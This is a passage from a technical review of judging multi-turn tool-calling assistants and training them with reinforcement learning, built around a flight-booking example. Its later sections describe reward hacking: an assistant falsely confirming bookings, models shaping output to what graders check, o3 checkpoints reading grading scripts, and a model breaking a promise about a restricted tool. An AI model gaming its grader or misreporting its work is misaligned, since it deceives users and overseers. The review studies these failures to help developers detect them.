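Finally, judges can excuse a late violation because the earlier turns were good. In the paper's example, an assistant helps with a hospital's software over a long conversation, and the user then asks for a script that switches off a security rule requiring a supervisor's badge. The better assistant refuses and the worse one writes the script, but judges often let the earlier help outweigh the violation. In the flight case, the assistant might book the right ticket and then read out a stranger's reservation on request. Judges also tended to prefer "I don't have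 a tool for that" to a refusal on policy grounds. For the stranger's reservation, that answer is weaker because it no longer applies once the assistant gets the tool.

### Evidence outside the log

The evaluators in Plan-RewardBench read recorded logs and called no tools, and the benchmark needs no access to the services behind those logs. An evaluator can find the flawed booking this way because the log contains the request that names flight A. But it couldn't detect the error from the log if the assistant requested flight B and the airline's system recorded flight A. A high score on Plan-RewardBench therefore doesn't show whether an evaluator would look up the reservation, or how it would interpret the result.

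A short literature search in December 2026 found no benchmark that tests tool-calling evaluators on multi-turn conversations with a user. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, from November 2026, also concludes that testing has fallen behind new methods, and calls for dedicated tests of how reliably evaluators seek evidence.

AJ-Bench, by Shi and colleagues, comes closest, although its tasks involve no dialogue. For its office and database tasks, it replays an agent's recorded actions to recreate the final state, then lets the judge inspect the result. When judging the same material, GPT-5-mini's F1 rose from 0.59 without tools to 0.72 with them, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 0.64 to 0.77. Using the same model on both sides matters, because Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75 without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini with them. GPT-5-mini's gain also varied by task and was 0.31 on PowerPoint files but only 0.02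 on databases.

A weak evaluator can have a respectable F1 score. If half of the trajectories are successes, an evaluator that passes every one has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. A test should separately report the share of failures that the evaluator wrongly passes, which in this case is 100%.

A judge could also guess from length alone, because successful attempts at a task are usually shorter than failed ones. Shi and colleagues guarded against this in the office tasks by choosing some long successes and some short failures, and conversation tests should do the same.

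### Resolved requests and finished conversations

The choice between scoring single requests and scoring whole dialogues can mislead as much as the choice of test cases. In ToolTurns, the benchmark by Gholami and colleagues, the best assistant, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 69.6% of requests but completed only 39.8% of three-request dialogues. The lower figure is more useful to a traveller who needs a flight, a change of date and a price in euros, because all three requests must succeed.

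The two measures rank the nine assistants in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.97, where 1 means the same order), so they are almost interchangeable for choosing between assistants. The rankings by dialogue quality and by resolved requests correlate at only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini ranked first for quality but eighth for resolved requests, at 56.3%, while GLM-5.2 ranked seventh for quality and second for resolved requests.

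Efficiency makes up a fifth of the quality score, which favours an assistant that does little. GPT-5.4-mini made 3.6 tool calls per dialogue, the fewest of any assistant, and sometimes gave up. On one problem it scored 0.925 out of 1 for quality even though it failed all three requests. People also agreed with the judge less on quality (a weighted kappa of 0.53) than on success (0.68).

For each request, the success judge receives only the messages, tool calls and results that belong to that request. If the traveller asks for the price in euros and the assistant reuses the $395 fare from the previous turn, the judge has no record of where the number came from and may treat it as invented. An assistant that repeated the search would look better supported. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge the problem but haven't measured its effect. It may explain some of the lower scores on follow-up requests.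 Claude Opus 4.8, for example, resolved 74.7% of opening requests but 65.4% and 68.6% of the two follow-ups. An evaluator of conversations should get the full trajectory even when it scores a single turn.

### Changing the judge, the rules or the order

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) graded 840 simulated customer-service conversations in six regulated fields, including banking and insurance. A program checked whether the final records were right. Fixed rules and a language-model judge then checked whether the assistant had followed the required procedure, such as telling customers about their rights. The final records were right in 69.29% of conversations, but only 13.81% passed both checks. A flight assistant would fail in the same way if it booked flight B before the traveller had agreed to the price.

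The language-model judge alone rejected 329 of the 466 conversations that had the right records but broke the procedure, so the headline result depends heavily on that judge. Yu and colleagues replaced it with a newer model and regraded 720 of the conversations. The verdict on procedure stayed the same in 92.22% of them. Much of this agreement could occur by chance, because most conversations fail under either judge. Two judges that each passed about 14% at random would agree about 75% of the time. Both gradings also used the same fixed rules, which can hide disagreement between the judges. The ranking of assistants barely changed, but one assistant's pass rate rose from 21.67% to 28.33%.

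Agreement between two judges doesn't show that either is right. The original judge matched one expert's labels on 88.33% of 120 conversations. The expert agreed with 83 of its 87 failing verdicts, but only 23 of its 33 passing ones. If this judge were used as a source of rewards, about three in ten of the conversations it rewarded would be faulty. The true error rate could be higher, because the team had used the same conversations to refine the judge.

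The rules can affect the pass rate more than the judge does. GPT-5.4 passed both checks in 20.83% of cases when the system submitted each form after the customer confirmed it. When GPT-5.4 submitted the forms itself, its pass rate was 0.83%, which rose to 18.33% after Yu and colleagues removed the rules that specifically penalised direct submission.

The effect of order is easier to test. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging*, had five judges compare pairs of call summaries and action items, then swapped the order within each pair. Two were ordinary language models. The other three were decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and give a probability for each, without writing out their reasoning.

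| Judge | Kind | Prefers the same response in both orders | Always picks the first | Always picks the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model | 83.5% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language model | 72.6% | 12.2% | 7.2% |
| JEV | Decision model | 67.9% | 1.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini-Decision-1 | Decision model | 56.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision model | 48.9% | 45.6% | 0.3% |

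Plan-RewardBench averages accuracy over both orders of each pair, which keeps position bias from favouring either side but also hides it. An accuracy of 70% could come from a judge that is right in both orders on 70% of pairs and wrong in both on the rest, or from one that is right in both orders on 40% and chooses by position on the other 60%. A test should therefore report consistency across orders as well as accuracy.

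An evaluator that does well in one format may do poorly in another. Clef, an open decision model, had an average agreement of 0.68 with a larger language model when grading support conversations from their messages and tool-call logs, but only 0.19 when choosing between two responses. Laskar and colleagues used two language models rather than people as references here, and those two agreed with each other at 0.62. Clef's scores therefore measure how closely it matches a stronger model, which may itself be wrong.

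Eight of the nine decision models also rarely recognised when a customer's request matched none of the listed intents, doing so in only 6% to 27% of cases. An evaluator with the same weakness would label a fare true or false when it should label it unverified.

### A test with and without tools

The protocol proposed below combines parts of these benchmarks to measure what tools add when an evaluator judges conversations. It has no results yet. It uses six types of pair, all based on the flight conversation.

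| Type | Better conversation | Worse conversation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed request | The booking request names flight B | The booking request names flight A | Keeping track of the new date |
| Hidden fault | The airline's records contain flight B | The log is identical, but the records contain flight A | Looking up the reservation |
| Changed fare | The assistant reports the $395 its search returned | The assistant guesses $430, which is now the fare | Judging a claim by the evidence at the time |
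| Needless call | The assistant converts the known fare | The assistant repeats the search, then gives the same answer | Resisting a show of effort |
| Failed call | The assistant adds the missing date of birth | The assistant sends the same request again | Recognising a real recovery |
| Late violation | The assistant refuses to reveal a stranger's booking | The assistant reveals it | Weighing the end of a good conversation |

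1. Build each pair on a copy of the airline's database, with a snapshot saved at every turn. Plant one fault at a known turn. Make versions with 3, 10 and 30 turns by adding ordinary requests, such as a choice of seat, so that length doesn't depend on the type of fault.
2. Have two people judge a sample of every type. Report how often they agree with each other and, separately, how often they agree with the labels. Keep these pairs out of any work on the evaluator's instructions.
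3. Run one evaluator under three conditions: with the log alone, with the log and today's records, and with the log and the snapshots. Keep the model, the instructions and the allowance for reasoning the same.
4. Present each pair in both orders and allow the verdict "cannot tell", which earns half a point.
5. Ask for the better conversation, the faulty turn and the type of fault. *RankJudge* (2026), which plants single flaws in multi-turn conversations, gives credit only when all three are right.
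6. Have the evaluator also pass or fail each conversation by itself, and count wrong passes and wrong failures separately.

The fifth step makes lucky guesses rare. If an evaluator must also identify one of ten turns and one of six faults, its chance of guessing right falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 120. For the hidden-fault pairs, where the assistant makes no mistake in either conversation, the evaluator should only have to identify which traveller has the right ticket.

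The tester can also use those pairs to check the test itself. Without tools, the evaluator receives two identical logs, so it should score 50%. A clearly higher score would mean that the material reveals the answer. With access to the records, the evaluator could score close to 100%. To confirm that it relies on the tool results, the tester can swap the two reservations its tools return, much as Li, Chai and colleagues altered the observations that Themis received, and check that the verdict reverses.

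Comparing results from the log alone with results from the snapshots shows how much the tools help. Comparing results from the snapshots with those from today's records shows the error caused by checking late, which should be largest for the changed fare. The reasoning allowance should be the same in every condition because extra reasoning can also raise scores. In AJ-Bench, raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its F1 from 0.72 to 0.76, although F1 fell to 0.74 at the highest setting.

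Every type needs enough pairs to support a conclusion of its own. Suppose tools correct f wrong verdicts and spoil b right ones among n pairs, leaving out "cannot tell" verdicts for simplicity. The gain and its standard error are

gain = (f − b) / n

standard error = √( f + b − (f − b)² / n ) / n

If 45 of 300 pairs are corrected and 15 are spoiled, the gain is 10 points with a standard error of 2.5, so the improvement is clear. With 60 pairs and the same proportions, the standard error rises to 5.6, and the same gain could be due to chance. Plan-RewardBench has only 51 safety pairs and 73 hard multi-turn planning pairs.

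Six types with 300 pairs each make 1,800 pairs. Comparing each pair in both orders under the two conditions with tools makes 7,200 comparisons. With two conversations per comparison and three checks per conversation, the evaluator makes 43,200 tool calls, which cost $216 at half a cent each, not counting the cost of running the model. Building the conversations and paying the annotators would cost far more.

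The developer should use the results for each type to decide how to use the evaluator. If tools help with hidden faults but today's records lead it to reject the correct $395 fare, the evaluator needs snapshots before it scores any training conversations. If it still scores needless searches higher, more access won't help, and the developer should retrain it on pairs that penalise them.

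## Training an assistant against the reward

An evaluator that passes its tests can supply rewards for training. For a conversation, the developer also has to decide how much credit each turn should get. Researchers disagree about how to do this, and the evidence for complex schemes is weaker than their headline results suggest.

### Four attempts at one booking

Most of the methods below build on Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The assistant makes several attempts at the same task, and the program compares each reward with the rest of the group. The advantage of attempt i is

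A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes what the assistant wrote in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the assistant has the flight conversation four times with a simulated traveller, and the evaluator scores each attempt 1 if the traveller gets the right ticket and 0 otherwise.

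| Successes out of four | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | +0.87 | −0.87 |
| 3 | +0.50 | −1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

The table uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by three rather than four. A rare success has a large effect on the update. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, the assistant learns nothing from the task.

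Every word the assistant wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage. If it searches correctly, books flight A by mistake and then converts the fare correctly, the update discourages the search and the conversion as much as the booking. These errors tend to cancel out, but only over many attempts, because good searches also occur in conversations that succeed. If a choice at one turn raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, the developer needs about 50 attempts of each kind before the difference is twice its standard error. If the choice adds only five points, the developer needs about 800 of each.

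### Turns that follow different histories

One remedy is to score every turn and compare turn k of one attempt with turn k of the others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, object that after a few turns the attempts have reached different states, so their k-th turns are no longer comparable. They split the difference between an attempt's final reward R and the average reward μ into three parts:

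R − μ = [ R − Q(S, a) ] + [ Q(S, a) − V(S) ] + [ V(S) − μ ]

S is the situation at the start of turn k, and a is what the assistant does there. V(S) is the average final reward from that situation, and Q(S, a) is the average after that action. The first bracket is luck in later turns, the second is the merit of the action, and the third is how good the situation already was, so only the second should count towards the turn.

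Suppose half the attempts at the flight conversation book B and half book A. Those that booked B succeed 90% of the time and those that booked A never do, so the average success rate, μ, is 0.45. Comparing attempts across these situations adds a bias of (G − 1)/G × (V(S) − μ), according to Li, Cao and colleagues' formula, where G is the group size and V(S) is the success rate in situation S. With four attempts, the bias is +0.34 for a reply about euros that follows the right booking and −0.34 for an identical reply that follows the wrong one.

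Reverse-Turn Policy Optimization compares only actions taken from the same situation. The assistant first completes one attempt while the program saves the state at every turn. Training starts at the last turn. The program restores the saved state, has the assistant continue from it several times, and updates the assistant based on how those continuations compare. It then moves back one turn and repeats this with the updated assistant, so the score for an early action reflects how the updated assistant will behave in later turns.

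This method uses the kind of snapshots that an evaluator of bookings needs anyway, but it requires far more conversation. For a ten-turn conversation with seven continuations from each turn, the assistant produces 395 turns per task, compared with 80 for eight ordinary attempts.

Li, Cao and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of maths and search questions, with no user involved. Average accuracy was 36.97% for the untrained model, 53.71% after GRPO and 61.66% after RTPO. RTPO's accuracy was therefore 7.95 percentage points higher than GRPO's. Their abstract reports a 21.50% improvement over GRPO, which is the difference between the two methods' relative gains over the untrained model.

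Better credit for turns may explain only a small part of that difference. The older methods had a separate fault because the assistant acted on a shortened history but trained on the full one. When Li, Cao and colleagues gave every method the full history, RTPO averaged 79.13% on four maths sets, and ARPO, a rival that also branches its attempts, averaged 78.15%. RTPO won by two questions out of 30 on one set and lost by two on another. The objection to comparing diverged attempts is sound, but this experiment left out GRPO, so it doesn't show how much the error lowers scores.

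### Credit at each tool call

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, estimate the value of each tool call without repeating any part of the attempt. They train assistants to search for short answers that the developer already knows. After every tool result, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the record so far, and the program measures how probable that model finds the correct answer. If d_k is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after k calls, plus a small constant, the credit for the next call is

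credit = log( d_k / d_(k+1) )

A call that halves the remaining gap, say from 2.0 to 1.0, earns a credit of log 2, or 0.69. A call that returns nothing useful earns 0, and one that widens the gap from 1.0 to 1.5 earns −0.41. The credits add up to the log of the ratio of the first gap to the last, so the assistant can't raise the total by adding searches that return nothing useful.

A search may return only a list of links, and the evidence appears when the assistant opens a page. Tao and colleagues therefore also give each call a share of the credit from the next two calls, then combine this with the ordinary GRPO advantage. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions over a fixed collection of documents, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 30.0% with GRPO and 35.6% with TRACE, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 36.4% and 42.6%. The assistants also did better on three benchmarks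 that use the live web. The method is sensitive to its settings. Giving turn credit too much weight cut the smaller model's score to 31.1%, and spreading credit over too many later calls cut it to 28.9%. Most of the controlled comparisons rest on single training runs.

The flight conversation has no short answer to predict. A developer could use "Flight B, 13 May" as the target, and the search that finds flight B would earn credit. But booking flight A wouldn't necessarily make that target less probable, since flight B would still be in the search results. TRACE could therefore reward the search and miss the wrong booking. Tao and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with short, checkable answers.

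### Rewarding only the outcome

The simplest alternative is to accept the noise and reward only the result. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that rewards for correct formats, tool names or successful calls discourage an assistant from experimenting. The assistant can also exploit those rewards, whereas an outcome reward leaves it free to reach the right result by any route.

The researchers first trained Qwen3 models on about 2,000 example conversations, then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train them on 165 shopping and airline tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the simulated user. The assistant attempted each task eight times and received a reward of 1 for completing it and 0 otherwise. The update excluded tokens written by the user and the tools. On the shopping tasks of τ²-bench, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 50.2% at the start, 58.2% after training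 on the examples, and 67.3% after reinforcement learning.

The telecom tasks are a better test of generalization than the shopping and airline tasks, which resemble the training data. Training on the examples lowered the telecom score from 24.8% to 19.3%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 28.3%. The examples still helped on BFCL's multi-turn tool-calling test, where reinforcement learning without them left the model's score at 19.3%, about where it had started, while the full procedure raised it to 28.4%.

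Zhao and colleagues also removed τ-bench's requirement that the assistant tell the user certain facts, because they found that it hindered learning to use the tools. Their reward therefore depends only on the assistant's actions, so a wrong price in a message does not lower the reward.

### Yes-or-no checklists

CM2, by Zhang, Song and colleagues, addresses tasks whose success a program can't verify, such as asking a useful question or suggesting a cheaper option. GPT-5 reads a reference conversation and writes a checklist for each turn, for about $0.10 per conversation. Each item is a yes-or-no question with a weight, a condition for passing and a pointer to the evidence in the reference. One item, from a conversation about buying a van, is whether the assistant proposed alternatives when the payments exceeded the user's $500 limit.

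Zhang, Song and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no decision varies less between readings than an open-ended mark does. This matters because group normalisation can turn a trivial difference between two marks into a large difference in advantage. The reward is

R = (1 / T) · Σₜ Σ_c w(t, c) · pass(t, c)

where T is the number of turns, w is the weight of item c at turn t, and the weights within a turn add up to 1. Suppose the checklist for the turn in which the traveller changes the date gives 0.3 for searching for 13 May, 0.5 for booking a flight on that day and 0.2 for stating the date correctly. The flawed version loses 0.5 on that turn. If it passes everything else, it scores (1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3, or 0.83, which is generous for a wrong ticket. CM2 can mark such an item as strict, in which case a failure ends the conversation.

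The checklist produces scores for individual steps, so the team could compare rewarding each step, each turn and the whole conversation. Step rewards gave the fastest early progress, but training then collapsed sooner and more severely. Training with a single reward for the whole conversation was slower but kept improving. The team attributes the difference to errors by the judge and the simulated tools, which average out over a conversation but enter the update more often when every step has its own reward. They recommend using detailed criteria and combining them into one score.

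On τ²-bench, a test of tool use in conversation, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 18.59% after training on examples and 26.76% after reinforcement learning with checklists. Further training on the reference conversations instead left it at 18.36%, so the gain did not come from extra data alone. On ToolSandbox, a similar test, the model's score rose from 56.19% to 68.20%, while the larger model that served as the judge scored 65.24%.

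CM2 needs no working tools, because a language model imitates their results whenever the assistant's calls differ from the recorded ones. This limits what the judge can detect, since it has no actual airline records to check. The user's messages come word for word from the reference conversation, so an assistant that sensibly departs from it may fail the checklist.

### Turn rewards and their calibration

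Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, keep turn rewards but set their values from data. They trained assistants on τ-bench's airline tasks. Their first scheme gave 1 for a tool call that exactly matched the reference solution, 0.3 for a lookup, 0.1 for any other change to the records and −0.1 for an error. The program normalised each turn's reward across the group, then added the advantage from the final outcome.

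The 0.3 reward was meant to encourage lookups, such as opening a reservation. But most attempts contain lookups, so after normalisation the reward became a turn advantage of only +0.05. The outcome advantage in a failed attempt was about −0.87, which is the value when two of four attempts succeed. Modecrua and colleagues calculated an average total advantage of −0.65 for lookups, so training suppressed a useful action it was meant to reward. That average fits lookups in failed attempts better than lookups in general, because the outcome advantage in a successful attempt would be about +0.87.

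In their remedy, the developer collects attempts (5,952 in this case) and measures how strongly the presence of each type of action correlates with success. Actions with almost no correlation get a reward of 0, and the others get rewards based on the correlation. The developer then recalculates the advantages, checks that each has the intended sign, and repeats the process if necessary. Lookups were almost equally common in passing and failing attempts (50.1% against 50.0%), so their reward went from 0.3 to 0. The reward for changes outside the reference solution went from 0.1 to −0.1. Modecrua and colleagues also cut the weight of the separate outcome term to 0.3, which reduces its effect in the example from −0.87 to −0.26.

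Lookups can be necessary even when their correlation with success is near zero. An assistant can't cancel a reservation it hasn't found, but nearly every attempt includes that lookup, so it doesn't distinguish success from failure. The penalty for other changes could also apply when an assistant cancels flight A after booking it by mistake, since the reference solution contains no cancellation.

The table gives the main results for their 30-billion-parameter model on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, with four conversations per task.

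| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.0% |
| Outcome reward, ordinary GRPO | 54.0% |
| Outcome reward, with advantages calculated for each turn | 68.0% |
| Original turn rewards | 54.0% |
| Calibrated turn rewards | 69.5% |

The assistant reached 54% with the original turn rewards and 68% with an outcome reward. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of that gap to the learning rate, which was three times higher in the better run. They attribute 25% to updates on uninformative turns and only 5%, or about 0.7 of the 14 points, to advantages with the wrong sign, which suppressed useful lookups.

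The results also do not establish that calibration beats an outcome reward. The difference between 68.0% and 69.5% is three conversations out of 200. With the 4-billion-parameter model, scores with calibrated rewards ranged from 59.1% to 68.0% across checkpoints and settings, while the untrained model scored 63.8%. The two runs with outcome rewards alone differ by 14 points, so the details of the algorithm can matter as much as the choice of reward.

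No one has compared the three approaches on equal terms. The next table shows τ²-bench scores, in percent, before and after reinforcement learning. The assistants started from different models and trained on different data, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Reward | Assistant | Shopping | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 32B, after examples | 58.2 → 67.3 | 31.1 → 45.4 | 19.3 → 28.3 |
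| Checklist, general data | 8B, after examples | 18.4 → 36.4 | 25.5 → 27.0 | 11.8 → 16.9 |
| Checklist, data resembling the benchmark | 8B, no examples | 43.6 → 54.2 | 30.0 → 33.0 | 22.4 → 37.0 |
| Calibrated turn rewards | 30B, after examples | – | 58.0 → 69.5 | – |

In both studies that tried finer rewards, poorly designed or noisy ones did worse than a single score for the conversation. A developer with access to the airline's records should therefore start with one reward based on the final ticket, and add checklist items for anything the records don't show, such as whether the assistant quoted the right price. Rewards for individual turns also multiply the evaluator's work, so the developer can leave them out until training on the conversation score stalls.

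### How training finds the evaluator's mistakes

Random mistakes by the evaluator mostly slow training down. Suppose it passes 10% of failures and fails 10% of successes, whatever the assistant did. Successes still get more reward than failures on average, but the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.8.

Mistakes that depend on the assistant's behaviour are far more dangerous. Suppose that in 2% of attempts before training, the assistant says a trip is confirmed without having booked anything, and the evaluator passes 90% of those attempts. These errors lower the evaluator's measured accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points, so a test could easily miss the problem. If honest attempts succeed 70% of the time and the evaluator judges them correctly, an assistant that always makes the false claim gets an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.7 for an honest one. Training will therefore favour the false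 claim, and once the assistant always makes it, the evaluator will be wrong 90% of the time.

The KL penalty, which keeps the assistant close to its starting point, now offers less protection. Zhao and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.001, and Tao and colleagues set the weight to zero. An evaluator that opens the airline's records would catch a false statement about a booking. But if the evaluator checks only bookings, the assistant can still earn reward from false statements about baggage rules or refunds.

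An assistant may also learn to pursue reward in general rather than through a single trick. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which is exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A model can learn one hack by habit without any notion of a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

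That last possibility makes reward-seeking hard to measure, because a model that follows the grader acts the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader and developers agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the two disagree. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows how much the model is influenced by what it believes the grader rewards.

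In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish a coding task without the tool. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke the promise.

| Version of OpenAI's o3, before safety training | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
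| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second experiment used harmless choices of coding style, such as which kind of loop to write. An open model that had learned to cheat on tests followed the grader's supposed preference by an average margin of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

These results come from coding tasks and from versions of o3 that had received no safety training, so they don't show how a finished assistant would treat a traveller. But they undermine the assumption that a high reward means the assistant has learned the intended goal. If the late version of o3 had scored well for honesty, it could have been because it expected a grader to reward honesty. The same doubt would apply to a flight assistant that reports failed bookings only when it expects someone to check.

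### What laboratories report

Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from the laboratories' own reports. Early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and shaped their output to match. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. Some o3 checkpoints searched for the grading script and read it. The assistant should therefore have no access to an evaluator's code, instructions or saved snapshots.

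Public accounts of how laboratories score conversations are incomplete and don't make clear how widely laboratories use graders that call their own tools. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in multi-turn environments that cover more than 150 simulated services, with rewards based on executable results or the state of the environment. The training emphasises correct state changes, recovery from tool errors and coordination with the user's instructions over several turns. This approach is similar to τ-bench's.

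For tasks that a program can't check, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference. Responses with fabricated citations or overconfident claims get no reward, an example of the fatal-error gate described earlier.

*OpenWebRL* (2026), a method for training agents that operate a web browser, checks each attempt against simple rules before calling the judge. It saves calls by not sending the judge attempts that break the required format or never finish. If the judge or the environment fails, the program leaves that attempt out of the update. A flight assistant needs the same protection. Without it, an outage in the airline's test system would look like a run of bad bookings.

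The simulated user is another source of error. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Evolving Synthetic Data to Verifiable-Reward RL*, warn that noise from user simulators can make reinforcement learning less efficient. Some companies now train partly on real use instead. Cursor, for example, trains its coding model, Composer 2, on live production traffic, according to *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* (2026). Training on real users removes the simulator's errors, but real users can wrongly believe a task is done, like the traveller who believes the trip is confirmed.

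### Signs to monitor during training

The average reward can rise because the assistant is improving or because it has found a weakness in the evaluator, and the average alone doesn't show which. Success rates aren't enough either. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) criticises the field for judging multi-turn reinforcement learning mainly by whether whole attempts succeed. The developer should track several measures, including one that isn't used in the reward.

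| Sign | Possible cause | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per turn rise while task success stays flat | The evaluator favours a show of effort | Whether the extra calls changed any later action |
| Reward rises but a separate check of the records doesn't improve | The assistant is exploiting the evaluator | A sample of highly rewarded conversations, read by people |
| More confirmations appear without a matching tool result | The evaluator accepts claims it hasn't checked | The log entry before each confirmation |
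| More prices become vague or unverifiable | Late checks have punished correct, precise answers | Verdicts on fares that have since changed |
| More groups have identical rewards | The tasks have become too easy, or were always too hard | Groups that all pass and groups that all fail, counted separately |
| Scores fall on an unfamiliar kind of task | The assistant has adapted too closely to its training tasks | Earlier checkpoints |

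Zhao and colleagues published several of these measures. As their assistants trained, the share of tasks in which every attempt failed went down and the share in which every attempt succeeded went up. The number of turns rose before settling at 21 to 23, while replies stayed about the same length. The assistants made fewer calls to the calculator, the "think" tool and the tool for transferring the user to a human. Zhao and colleagues read this as greater efficiency, which is plausible for the transfers. The drop in calculator calls may have a less favorable explanation. The reward ignored what the assistant told the user, so a correct sum that appeared only in a message received no reward.

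The last row of the table matters because an assistant can get worse well before training ends. In one of Modecrua and colleagues' runs with an outcome reward, the 4-billion-parameter model improved slightly by step 60 and declined significantly after step 70. Regular tests on held-out tasks would catch this if the developer has kept the earlier checkpoints. In a summary of their study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues recommend also auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking, rather than waiting for the finished model. An audit has to do more than read the model's reasoning, because the model can act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

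More tool calls are not necessarily a fault, since they can come with better answers. Li, Cao and colleagues compared assistants trained with two methods, RTPO and SeeUPO, rather than one assistant at two points in training. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the RTPO assistant made 613 searches and the SeeUPO assistant made 254. The RTPO assistant's F1 was also higher, at 64.89% compared with 54.27%. On 2Wiki, a similar set, the RTPO assistant made 867 searches and the SeeUPO assistant made 253, but the RTPO assistant's F1 was only slightly higher, at 64.35% compared with 63.78%.

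If the extra calls achieve nothing, the developer can reward them less. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to verify scientific claims, gives a bonus to correct attempts that use close to the fewest tool calls in their group. Requiring correctness stops the assistant from earning the bonus by giving up early, but it also makes the evaluator's accuracy more important. With a late check, the assistant that guessed $430 without searching would count as correct and have made the fewest calls, so it would earn the largest reward in the group.
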